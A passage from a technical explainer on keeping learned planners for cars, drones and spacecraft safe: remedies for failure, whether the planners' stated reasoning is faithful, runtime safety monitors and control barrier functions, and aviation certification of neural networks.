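These failures are all accidental, but an attacker could also cause failures on purpose. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that tamper with the training data or with what the machine sees or is told. Failure rates from ordinary operation don't apply to attacks, because an attacker looks for the inputs that the planner handles worst.

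### How much the remedies help

**Broader data** has the clearest supporting evidence. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly retrained the trajectory-producing part of one model, ReCogDrive, on scenes with inserted hazards. The model then braked much more effectively, including for objects it hadn't seen in training and in unedited real scenes, and its ordinary driving hardly got worse. It could evidently recognise the hazards already but lacked examples of how to respond.

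Such training can also make a planner too cautious. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that training the AutoVLA model on failures raised the share of hazard scenes it got through without a collision from 56% to 74%. But it braked unnecessarily 13% of the time in matching scenes with no hazard. Another model, LAW, had no collisions before this training, but only because it barely moved. Collision rates therefore mean little unless testers also report the vehicle's progress.

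**Closed-loop training** trains the planner on the results of its own actions, which directly addresses compounding error. Zhou and colleagues trained their drone model in 3D reconstructions of scenes. The drone tried detours to the left and right of obstacles, and the model learned to copy those that reached the goal without touching anything. The model also received corrections based on the drone's distance from each obstacle. In 170 simulated obstacle tests, safe flights rose from 31% to 78%, while success on ordinary tasks stayed at about 76%. Six real flights are too few to show how much of this gain would carry over outside the simulator.

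The result also depends on which actions the simulator carries out. After closed-loop training, AutoVLA's collision-free rate in the open-loop test was 57.5%, barely above the original 56%. ReCogDrive had a similar result, possibly because its training setup carried out only the first point of each plan. Training would then have improved that point, while the test scored the whole trajectory.

An **ensemble** is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task. A car with five networks can go ahead if they propose similar trajectories and slow down if they disagree. This works only if the networks fail in different ways, which is hard to ensure when they share training data. Five large networks also need about five times the computing power of one, which is more than a drone or a satellite has.

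**Out-of-distribution detection** checks whether an input resembles the training data. Typically, software measures how far the network's internal representation of a scene is from its representations of training scenes, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a set threshold. SAGES uses such a monitor to reject unfamiliar instructions to a spacecraft.

False alarms are a serious problem when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those but flags 1% of ordinary scenes. In 10,000 scenes, it raises about 100 false alarms and one real one. A car that stopped for every alarm would be a hazard, so designers would have to choose a milder response, such as slowing down, or accept that the detector will miss more unfamiliar scenes.

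A detector can also miss dangerous scenes that look normal. Any driving model's training data includes pedestrians in streets, even if it has few examples of emergency braking, and a picture of a road on a wall is designed to look like a real road. The benchmarks above tested planners on their own, so they don't show how many of the failures an ensemble or a detector would have caught.

### Why confidence is unreliable when it matters most

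A learned planner may not report low confidence when its plan is likely to be wrong, because the confidence comes from the same network and training data as the plan. If the network hasn't learned to distinguish a printed road from a real one, it has no internal signal that the plan is doubtful.

The form of the output adds to the problem. A network that picks from a fixed list of moves gives each one a probability, and these must add up to 100%, so it can't indicate that every move is bad unless its designers included that as an option. A planner that generates trajectories from random noise can produce several and compare them, but close agreement shows only that the network is consistent, since all of the trajectories may still hit a pedestrian.

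A planner is calibrated if its confidence matches its results. For example, about 99% of the plans it gives 99% confidence should turn out to be right. Developers can check this, but a planner can be calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident in rare scenes. Suppose it gives 99% confidence to 10,000 plans, 9,900 for ordinary scenes and 100 for rare ones. If 9,860 of the ordinary plans and 40 of the rare ones are right, the total is 9,900 and the planner is perfectly calibrated overall, even though 60% of its plans for rare scenes are wrong.

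Developers could address this by checking calibration separately for rare scenes, but they would need many examples. By the 3/p rule, they would need tests at about 3,000 flooded underpasses without a mistake to support a claim of 99.9% confidence there, and separate tests for every other kind of rare scene they could think of.

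## Does a planner's written reasoning explain its actions?

Unlike *EponaX*, Alpamayo outputs a sentence of reasoning as well as a trajectory. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* promotes these sentences as a way to provide "transparency and safety auditing". If the sentences gave the real reasons for the car's actions, an investigator could read the cause of a crash from the log, and a developer could search for past drives that ended safely despite bad reasoning.

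### What makes an explanation faithful

Suppose a planner writes "stop for the pedestrian ahead". The sentence is accurate if there is a pedestrian ahead, and it agrees with the planned trajectory if that trajectory brings the vehicle to a stop. It is faithful only if the pedestrian led the model to stop. If the model stopped because the car in front was braking, and would have stopped without the pedestrian, the sentence is unfaithful even though it is accurate and agrees with the trajectory.

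Anyone with the recording can check accuracy and agreement, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment, such as removing the pedestrian from the images and running the model again.

An explanation can also accurately reflect why a planner acted but be false about the road. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty suburban road in the CARLA simulator. The car got stuck in all four trials while the model wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced its text with a sentence about accelerating, the car finished the route every time. The text about imaginary obstacles was apparently part of the reason the car had stopped.

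### Scoring 300 explanations

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded scenes, changing only the random seed. They report a "reasoning fidelity" of 42.5%, 94 missed pedestrians, and a mean agreement of 48.3% between text and trajectory. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers scored the text.

The 42.5% is the average of two scores, 35.3% for objects and 49.6% for actions. For the object score, a program searched the text for keywords and compared them with labels of what was in the scene. It divided the number of objects the model correctly mentioned by the number that were either mentioned or relevant. If there was a car ahead, another in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement, and the model wrote only about the car ahead, it scored one out of three. But NVIDIA trained Alpamayo to give the cause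 of its decision in one sentence, not to list its surroundings. The model mentioned something that wasn't there in only 8.9% of outputs.

A "missed" pedestrian was one the model didn't mention. Pedestrians counted as relevant if they were up to 30 metres ahead or behind and up to 15 metres to either side, including many who had no bearing on the driving. Each scene was run three times, so the 94 cases could come from as few as 32 scenes and don't show that the model failed to see 94 people.

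The agreement score of 48.3% is harder to explain. The trajectory always matched when the model wrote that it would keep its lane or nudge sideways, and it matched 69% of the time for slowing down and 62% for stopping. All of these rates are above 48.3%, and the 78 mismatches that Mayumu and colleagues list are only 26% of the 300 outputs. The rest of the shortfall may come from text in which the program found no action to check. The test for stopping was also strict, because the planned speed had to fall below 0.5 metres per second by the end. A car braking comfortably from 50 km/h, at 2 m/s², would still be moving at about 1.1 metres per second at the end of Alpamayo's 6.4-second plan.

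So the headline scores measure accuracy and agreement, neither of them very well, and they don't measure faithfulness at all.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) manually reviewed 150 pairs of text and trajectory that a newer version, Alpamayo 1.5, produced in simulated drives. They rejected a third of the texts, mostly for claims that the images didn't support. They judged 61 of 75 texts about lane keeping to be sound, but only 16 of 42 about lane changes. For 26 of the 100 sound texts, the trajectory didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. The reviewers picked scenes for variety, so these aren't rates for ordinary driving, but a mismatch in roughly one plan in four is more believable than one in two.

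### When the explanation changes

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both of NVIDIA, ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of damage: four levels of random noise, darkness, glare, light fog and heavy fog. They reset the random seed for each of the roughly 18,000 trials, so only the damage to the images could change the output.

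The text changed in 34% of the damaged trials. In those trials, the trajectory moved by an average of 21.8 metres, 5.3 times the average of 4.1 metres when the text stayed the same.

Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts at the plan's 64 points. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives a typical shift per point of about 0.5 metres with unchanged text and 2.7 metres with changed text. Priyadershi and Frtunikj count a trajectory as unsafe when their measure exceeds 5 metres, which is a typical shift of only about 0.6 metres per point.

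A different plan also isn't necessarily worse. In the dark images, the text changed 39% of the time, but the average distance from the human driver's path rose by only 5 centimetres. Even the heaviest noise raised that distance only from 2.0 to 2.3 metres.

Still, changed text was a fairly good sign that the plan had moved. With light noise, the text changed in 79% of the trials with large shifts in the plan and in 4% of the others. With the heaviest noise, those figures were 63% and 27%. A car couldn't use this method directly, because it would have no clean image to compare with the noisy one. Comparing each sentence with the previous one might work, but the random seed would have to stay fixed, because Mayumu and colleagues found that changing only the seed changed the text in 88 of their 100 scenes.

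### A warning signal can lack a causal explanation

The first study suggests that nobody should trust the text, and the second suggests that it is a useful proxy for safety. Both can be right if damaged images disturb the part of the network that feeds both the text and the trajectory, because the two will then tend to change together even if neither affects the other.

The correlations fit this reading but don't prove it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the text and changes in the trajectory, but they calculated it from eight averages, one for each kind of damage. The 0.99 figure mainly shows that worse damage disturbs both outputs more. Across individual trials the correlation is 0.53, so whether the text changed accounts for about 28% of the variation in how far the trajectory moved (0.53² ≈ 0.28). Under the heaviest noise the correlation falls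 to 0.38, and trajectories moved by 8.6 metres on average even when the text stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational rather than causal.

Limiting NVIDIA's model to one token of text, which removes its reasoning, made its trajectories worse. The average error was 11.8% lower with the reasoning. This doesn't establish that the reasoning guides the driving, because NVIDIA trained the model to write before it plans, and the trajectories may have worsened because cutting the text off puts it in an unfamiliar situation. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes driving models that still planned well when trained without written reasoning.

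*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) notes that reasoning can also be functional, meaning it improves the driving, without being faithful. Yu and colleagues cite a human evaluation of Alpamayo models in which reinforcement learning often improved the trajectories while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

### Editing the text and the scene

A counterfactual test changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, let four models write their reasoning, edited it, and had each model plan from the edited version. Any edit can disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras for comparison. The table gives the average change in the planned path, in metres.

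| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |
| Text replaced with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision swapped for one from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision rewritten as a different one | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

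AutoVLA and ORION depended mostly on the presence of normal-looking text and much less on its meaning. Changing the meaning did affect Alpamayo 1.5, although the largest effect was only a fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras. Only one of the three changes of meaning strongly affected Alpamayo-R1. According to Manalu and colleagues, the R1 model they tested had only imitation training, whereas version 1.5 also had reinforcement learning, which may have linked its text and trajectory more closely.

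Nguyen and colleagues found a similar contrast in ORION. Its actions usually agreed with its text, more often than Alpamayo's did. Inserting a passage that ORION had written before braking shortened the planned path at 82% of steps. But shuffling the passage's words into nonsense had almost exactly the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. So ORION's text and actions agreed mainly because both depended on the same images.

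With Alpamayo 1.5, inserting a sentence about a car ahead made the simulated car travel 20 metres less in six seconds on an empty road. When a pedestrian stood near the kerb, the unedited model always stopped, but after text about a clear road was inserted, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. It also hit a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four trials, but it always stopped for a parked car. The CARLA simulator's graphics are unfamiliar to Alpamayo and probably made it rely on text more than it would on a real road.

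Making a planner follow its written reasoning gives investigators a better account of its actions, but also means a false sentence in that reasoning can cause a crash.

Editing the text also tests only whether the text affects the planner's actions. A planner could ignore its text and still report its reasons correctly. To test whether the stated reasons were correct, Manalu and colleagues erased from the images the object each model had cited. The new text never mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new trajectory didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but its planned path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

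Yu and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5's plans ended on the side stated in its written reasoning in only 71 of 155 cases, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, which is no better than chance. These figures probably overstate the problem, because on a road that bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still finish well to the right of where it was pointing. They show one such plan, which ended 6.6 metres to the right. When they gave their checking software the position of the lane, it raised fewer false alarms.

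### Commit2Drive

Developers could instead train the planner to do what it states. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, built a small driving model that first commits to one of four speed decisions (stop, slow, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as the speed to reach. A fixed rule then classifies any three-second trajectory using the same terms. For example, a trajectory with a final speed below 0.5 metres per second is classified as "stop". Software can therefore check every plan against its commitment without interpreting prose.

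Ordinary recordings can't teach a planner to obey such a commitment. Each scene comes with only one decision and one trajectory, so the planner can learn the trajectory from the images and ignore the decision. Zhang, Shum and Breckon therefore changed the timing of each recorded path to create a version for every other decision that was safe and legal in that scene. All versions of a scene had the same images, and only the decision given to the planner differed, so it had to use the decision to predict the right trajectory.

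In simulation, Commit2Drive's plan contradicted its stated decision on 1.8% of frames, compared with 83.5% for MindDrive, the model it builds on. MindDrive's rate is high partly because its looser wording was translated into four categories. When the researchers checked only whether the car should yield, MindDrive's rate was 19.8% and Commit2Drive's was 0.8%. When they forced Commit2Drive to take a different decision, its trajectory changed to match on at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. Removing the retimed paths raised Commit2Drive's contradiction rate from 2% to 25%, a larger increase than removing any other component caused.

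Commit2Drive's written commitment covers speed but not steering, and training encourages the plan to match it without guaranteeing that it will. The car also replans constantly, so what it went on to do still differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames. A log entry of "slow down" is therefore good evidence of what the car planned at that instant, but poor evidence of what it did over the next three seconds. Commit2Drive makes the car more likely to plan a stop when it has written "stop", but the commitment doesn't include a reason, and the model may have chosen to stop for reasons it didn't write down.

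### What an investigator can infer

Suppose a car pulls out round a delivery van and hits a cyclist, and the model's logged reasoning for that moment is "pass the stopped van since the oncoming lane is clear". An investigator can conclude that the model wrote something false, and that its text and trajectory agreed. The text doesn't establish that the model failed to detect the cyclist, or that it would have waited if it had detected them.

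If the sentence had left out the cyclist, that would show even less, because the model usually gives one reason rather than a full list. A mention of the cyclist would not prove that the planner had responded to the cyclist either. Theodoridis and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 recognised a pedestrian standing in the lane at similar rates in their text (60% and 56%). But with two seconds to react, Alpamayo 1.5's safety score improved by 36 percentage points and Alpamayo 2's by only 16.

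The investigator would learn more by rerunning the model than by reading the log. If the manufacturer had kept the original images, motion data, software version and random seed, the investigator could edit the sentence, or erase the cyclist from the images, and see whether the plan changed. The result would be evidence about that one decision.

A developer can use written reasoning as a warning signal in a safety case if it has measured how many bad plans the signal catches and how many false alarms it raises. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 27% of the plans that contradicted sound text were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that matched. But two of the nine unsafe plans matched their text, so even a perfect check for contradictions would have missed them. A confident explanation also isn't evidence that the cameras are working. When given badly corrupted images, Alpamayo-R1 still generated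 text saying that the lane ahead was clear, worded as confidently as before.

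## Can a separate safety check contain an unreliable planner?

A learned planner's confidence and written reasoning can both fail to reveal a bad plan. Engineers can add separate software that checks every command before the machine carries it out, an approach called runtime assurance. This approach can also protect a machine that a person is controlling. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a tight turn. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A program called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It could do this without identifying why the jet was diving, because it only had to detect that a crash was imminent.

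### How the check works

With a learned planner in the pilot's place, the software repeats four steps:

1. The planner proposes a command or a trajectory.
2. A monitor predicts the result, using the machine's position and speed and its equations of motion.
3. If the machine would stay within its limits, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it would cross a limit, a simpler controller takes over, for example by braking.

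The monitor has to act while the simpler controller can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything, so it is still within its limits, but it can no longer stop in time. They call a state safe only if the machine can stay within its limits from then on.

The monitor is attractive mainly because it works the same way whatever the planner is. Engineers can verify a small program based on known equations much more easily than a network with billions of parameters. They also don't have to verify the monitor again when the planner changes, whereas evidence from road driving weakens with each new version. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in a planner, not replace it. They also point out that the proof fails if the real machine behaves very differently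 from the equations.

Some systems switch entirely to a backup controller, as Astrobee did when it returned to NASA's ordinary controller during its first docking attempt. Others filter the command, changing it only as much as the limits require. The optimiser in SAGES similarly adjusts a draft path near a satellite.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes decelerate it at 6 m/s², starting half a second after the command. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before the brakes act and 20² / (2 × 6) = 33 metres while slowing down, so it needs about 43 metres to stop. A monitor that switches to full braking must do so while the obstacle is still at least that far away.

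A filter can start earlier and more gently by using a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the state of the machine. Engineers choose the function so that h(x) ≥ 0 marks the safe states. For this car, a suitable choice is

h = d − 0.5v − v²/12

where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. This is the distance that would be left if the car braked to a stop. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

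dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where dh/dt is how fast h is changing and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is near zero. If α is 1 per second, h can lose at most 63% of its value in any second, so it never drops below zero. The table gives what the filter would require of a car travelling at 20 m/s.

| Distance to obstacle | h | What the filter requires |
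|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 37 m | Acceleration of no more than 4.3 m/s² |
| 63 m | 20 m | No acceleration |
| 53 m | 10 m | Braking of at least 2.6 m/s² |
| 43 m | 0 m | Braking of at least 5.2 m/s² |

In these figures, the brakes respond at once and the half second is kept as a margin, but a real filter would have to model the delay. Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's. With a smaller α, the car would have to start slowing sooner, for example at 83 metres instead of 63 if α were 0.5 per second.

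All of this depends on an accurate distance measurement. Suppose the perception software places the obstacle 20 metres too far away. The switching monitor triggers full braking when the measured distance reaches 43 metres, but the obstacle is actually 23 metres away. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 13 metres to slow down. It hits the obstacle at about 56 km/h, even though the monitor and the brakes both worked as designed. An extra 20 metres of margin would have prevented this crash, but no margin would help if the software never detected the obstacle.

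### Margins that depend on the road

The assumed braking power can be wrong too. On snow, the same car might slow at only 2 m/s² and need 110 metres to stop. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety rules, including the control barrier functions that Ames and colleagues applied to cruise control in 2014, usually have fixed settings. These settings either make a car needlessly slow on dry asphalt or are dangerous on ice.

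VLM-CASE uses a vision-language model to set safety limits rather than to drive the car. Every two seconds, the model uses the front-camera image to label the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather, the time of day and the lighting. A table converts the surface label into a friction coefficient μ (0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow), and the other labels give a visibility score. The safety rules assume weaker braking when friction is lower and require a longer gap to the car in front when visibility is worse.

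The rules also account for braking and steering using the same grip:

√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg

Here aₓ is the acceleration or braking, a_y is the sideways acceleration in a bend, and g is 9.8 m/s². On snow the limit is 1.96 m/s², so a car that uses 1.6 m/s² in a bend has about 1.1 m/s² left for braking. An ordinary controller drives the car within these limits and chooses a new command 20 times a second.

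In the hardest test, run in the CARLA simulator, a car in front braked hard to a stop. Each controller had 18 runs in each set of conditions. A run succeeded if the controlled car stayed in its lane and stopped at a safe distance.

| Controller | Dry road, clear day | Wet road, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 100% | 50% | 6% |
| Vision-language model adjusts the driving, not the limits | 100% | 78% | 50% |
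| Fixed limits for good conditions | 100% | 94% | 50% |
| VLM-CASE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With fixed limits, the car usually kept far enough back, but on snow it braked and steered harder than its grip allowed and slid out of its lane. VLM-CASE also did better on snow with no car in front. It completed all 18 runs by slowing down before bends, while the car with fixed limits completed six. When following another car at a steady speed, VLM-CASE kept an average gap of 24 metres on a clear day and 48 metres on an unlit night.

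These are strong results for a simulator, but 54 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 5%. The safety guarantee also now depends on a learned model labelling the road correctly. The vision-language model got all four labels right in 98% of test images, but those images came from the same simulator as its training images. Before that training, it did so in only 43%. A real road may also have black ice, which can look like wet asphalt. If the model labelled snow as dry, the car would use dry-road limits, and the controller with such limits failed in half of the snow runs.

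### The dispute over validation layers

Waymo calls its onboard validation layer "non-negotiable" for running driverless cars safely at scale. The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if the trajectory breaks one or risks a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". Axios noted that a high safety bar also benefits Waymo commercially, because the company has a long head start in testing. Waymo's public accounts of the layer don't include figures for how often it intervenes or how many crashes it has prevented.

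The most detailed case for relying on end-to-end learning comes from Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, in a talk posted as *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). One of Elluswamy's examples is a car that moves into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A programmer would have to decide in advance how bad it is to drive through a puddle or cross into the other lane, but the right answer depends on the scene. Elluswamy also argues that a system with separate perception and planning loses information between the two, such as how uncertain a detection is.

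In another example, a car ahead of a Tesla on a highway spun out of control, hit the barrier and bounced back. The Tesla started braking, at about 4 m/s², before the other car reached the barrier. A simple monitor that extended the spinning car's current path in a straight line would probably have predicted that it was leaving the lane. Elluswamy chose these examples, so they show what the network can do but not how reliably.

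Wayve makes a similar argument. In July 2026, Shirouzu reported for Reuters that Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, thinks pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in unpredictable situations. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that combinations of rules and learning often get "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. But he said the design itself has to be safe, because developers can't simply add data and hope the errors disappear. According to Shirouzu, Wayve's system maps the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. Wayve seems to object more to hand-written rules than to safety checks in general.

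These arguments are convincing about how a car should choose between acceptable manoeuvres, but less convincing as objections to a narrow check. A monitor can allow the car to drive either through a puddle or around it, without assessing which is better, as long as the car could still stop before hitting anything. The difficulty grows as designers add rules, because a check that never let the car cross the centre line would block the sensible way round the puddle. Waymo's layer checks traffic laws, so it presumably needs exceptions, which Waymo hasn't described.

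*AutoAgent0* (2026) compares the same planners with and without a separate check in simulation. Neither Waymo nor its rivals have published such a comparison. The check is rule-based and uses its own object detectors. If it rejects all the planner's trajectories, a vision-language model proposes moves such as braking, going round the obstacle or reversing, which must pass the same rules. On the Fail2Drive test of unfamiliar hazards, all three planners scored better with the check and this fallback, and collisions with pedestrians and animals nearly disappeared. However, the researchers had trained extra detectors for pedestrians and stationary obstacles for this test, so some of the gain may come from better detection rather than from the checking.

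Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other." The public evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion about the cars now on the road.

### How independent is the checker?

Waymo describes its validation layer as a separate "AI-based" system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. This weakens the usual argument for runtime assurance, that the monitor is simple enough to verify. A learned monitor needs its own evidence about training data, rare scenes and unfamiliar conditions, much as the planner does.

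The checker may also make the same mistakes as the planner. Waymo's foundation model generates trajectories and also provides the detected objects and other signals that the validation layer uses to check them. The company hasn't said whether that layer also has its own way of detecting objects.

Suppose a planner proposes 100 dangerous trajectories, and the checker misses one in 100 when it has correct information. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the planner's, about one dangerous trajectory gets through. But suppose 20 of the 100 are dangerous because the perception software missed an object, and the checker uses the same software. Then all 20 get through, along with about one of the other 80, and better rules in the checker could not bring the total below 20.

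Separate detectors help contain an unreliable planner, as long as they don't share blind spots. *AutoAgent0*, for instance, checks for disagreements between the camera and the lidar.

A learned checker could recognise hazards that distances and speeds don't capture. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, a stopping-distance formula would let the car drive past. It would also let the car drive into floodwater or continue past a police officer's raised hand if nothing solid was in the way. A checker that recognises such hazards can prevent more kinds of accident but is harder to verify, so designers may want a simple monitor for collisions and a learned one for everything else.

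### A spacecraft framework that combines both

In October 2026, the Aerospace Corporation, a US nonprofit that advises government space programmes, proposed pairing a "watchdog" with a "guardrail" (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*). The watchdog warns that a learned controller may be about to perform badly, and the guardrail enforces fixed limits. The guardrail can put the spacecraft in a safe mode or hand over to a simpler controller that finishes the task.

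The framework aims to close what Hobbs and colleagues call a "trust gap", in which operators distrust learned controllers that have had little testing and so give them little test time. Developers therefore start with simulations, then run the controller on the spacecraft's own type of processor, then connect real flight hardware. For controllers that use cameras or other sensors, robots can imitate the spacecraft's motion. The controller goes into orbit only after these steps, with the watchdog and guardrail in place. Hobbs and colleagues rely on these tests because mathematical proofs about neural networks still work only for small problems.

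The team applied the framework to a small satellite, a 6U CubeSat. A neural network chose which way the satellite should point, while other software turned it. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the processor and eight with flight hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated the pointing commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

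In orbit, the satellite behaved much as the ground tests had predicted, and its orientation typically differed by less than five degrees. This is good evidence that ground tests can predict how a small learned controller will behave in space, at least for a task that doesn't involve interpreting images.

The watchdog, called BetterNet, is a statistical model that uses the network's internal signals to estimate how likely the network is to meet both pointing requirements. Its estimate began to fall about 900 seconds into the data from orbit, and the satellite stopped meeting the target requirement at about 1,250 seconds. Operators would have had nearly six minutes' warning.

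But the network had correctly turned the sensor away from the target because the Sun was getting too close. The watchdog had therefore predicted a conflict between pointing at the target and avoiding the Sun, rather than a bad decision. One event also can't show how often the watchdog would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. The situation resembled the simulations used to build BetterNet, so the test doesn't show whether it works in unfamiliar conditions, where operators would need it most.

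Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrail's results for a later paper, so the case study doesn't show that a guardrail could have contained the network if the network had chosen a dangerous direction.

### Needless interventions

False alarms are as much of a problem for a monitor as for a detector of unfamiliar scenes. Suppose a car's monitor checks ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in 1,000. If the car brakes at each rejection, it will brake unnecessarily about every 100 seconds, and another driver may run into the back of it. Reducing this to once an hour would require the monitor to wrongly reject only one plan in 36,000.

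Designers again have to trade false alarms against missed dangers, and *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this choice explicit. The designer sets the largest share of unsafe trajectories that the monitor may miss, such as 5%, or one in 20. The method then aims to keep false alarms as low as possible within that limit.

Where the monitor sits in the system also matters. According to Hobbs and colleagues, guardrails that can act only on waypoints tend to intervene unnecessarily. A guardrail with access to the low-level commands can make smaller corrections and enforce several limits at once. Even so, *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how a safety filter should intervene, and that most filters either act fully or not at all.

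A safety filter's corrections can also lead to new errors. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains that they may take a robot into situations missing from its training demonstrations. This can start the same chain of errors as when a planner drifts off course by itself, and the filter may have to step in repeatedly. The paper proposes training the model on more varied demonstrations. A vehicle can also get stuck after avoiding a crash, as the car did in some of the *AutoAgent0* tests when the software found no permitted way to continue.

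### When no safe state is within reach

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a delivery van 15 metres ahead. With the same brakes as before, the car needs 23 metres to stop. No command can make h positive in time, so even a perfect monitor can only reduce the impact speed, here to about 35 km/h.

To prevent the collision, the monitor would have had to slow the car before anyone was visible. The car can stop within 15 metres if it is doing no more than 39 km/h, but if someone might step out five metres ahead, the limit falls to 19 km/h. A car that drove past every parked van at that speed would repeatedly hold up traffic. Engineers therefore have to decide which hidden dangers the monitor should assume. That decision again depends on how much risk a journey is worth, which they can't determine by proving that the monitor works.

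A probe entering orbit around a planet presents a harder problem, because the monitor can't make it safe by shutting down the engine. The backup controller has to complete the burn itself. But if engineers already trust a simple controller to do that, they have little reason to use a learned planner for the burn.

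## How do aviation and space standards treat learned software?

Engineers can trust a simple backup controller partly because they can trace each line of its code to a requirement. Civil aviation bases its software rules on this traceability. Nobody can do the same for a trained network, so regulators and manufacturers are trying to agree on other evidence. So far they are close to agreement only for networks whose failure would do limited harm.

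### How DO-178C ties requirements to code

The FAA and EASA accept DO-178C as the standard for aircraft software. It sorts software into five design assurance levels (DALs) by the harm a failure could cause. A failure at level A could be catastrophic, one at level C could noticeably reduce safety margins or overload the crew, and one at level E would not affect safety.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the level A process. Developers turn requirements for the whole system into high-level and then low-level software requirements, and write code and tests from those. Every link must be traceable in both directions.

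Suppose an uncrewed aircraft must turn back once its battery falls to 30%. A programmer writes a line that compares the charge with 30, and testers try 31%, 30% and 29%. An inspector can trace the requirement to the line and its tests, or trace the line back to the requirement. A line that traces back to no requirement is "extraneous code", and the inspector will object to it even if it works. Testers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests ran. Low coverage means the aircraft could do something they have never tested.

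### Where a trained network breaks the chain

If a network decides when to turn back, the program that runs it is short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition. Developers can trace and test it in the usual way. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training, and no weight or identifiable group of weights corresponds to the 30% rule. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) notes that the parameters of a network's intermediate layers can't be mapped to requirements. Read literally, the rule on extraneous code would disallow every weight in the network.

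Structural coverage also stops being useful, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, make this point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

The lack of traceability in learned software is a bigger problem than randomness, which people often blame. Developers train a network on examples instead of giving it a rule, so they can't read off what it will do in the cases between those examples. This remains true even when its output is repeatable. A network whose weights no longer change will normally give the same output for the same input, and even a planner that starts from random noise, as *EponaX* does, becomes repeatable if its developers fix the random seed.

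Engineers also have to fit the trained network onto a small processor for flight, perhaps by rounding the weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this can introduce subtle discrepancies between the trained network and the one that flies, so test results from the training computer don't automatically apply to the aircraft.

### Learning assurance

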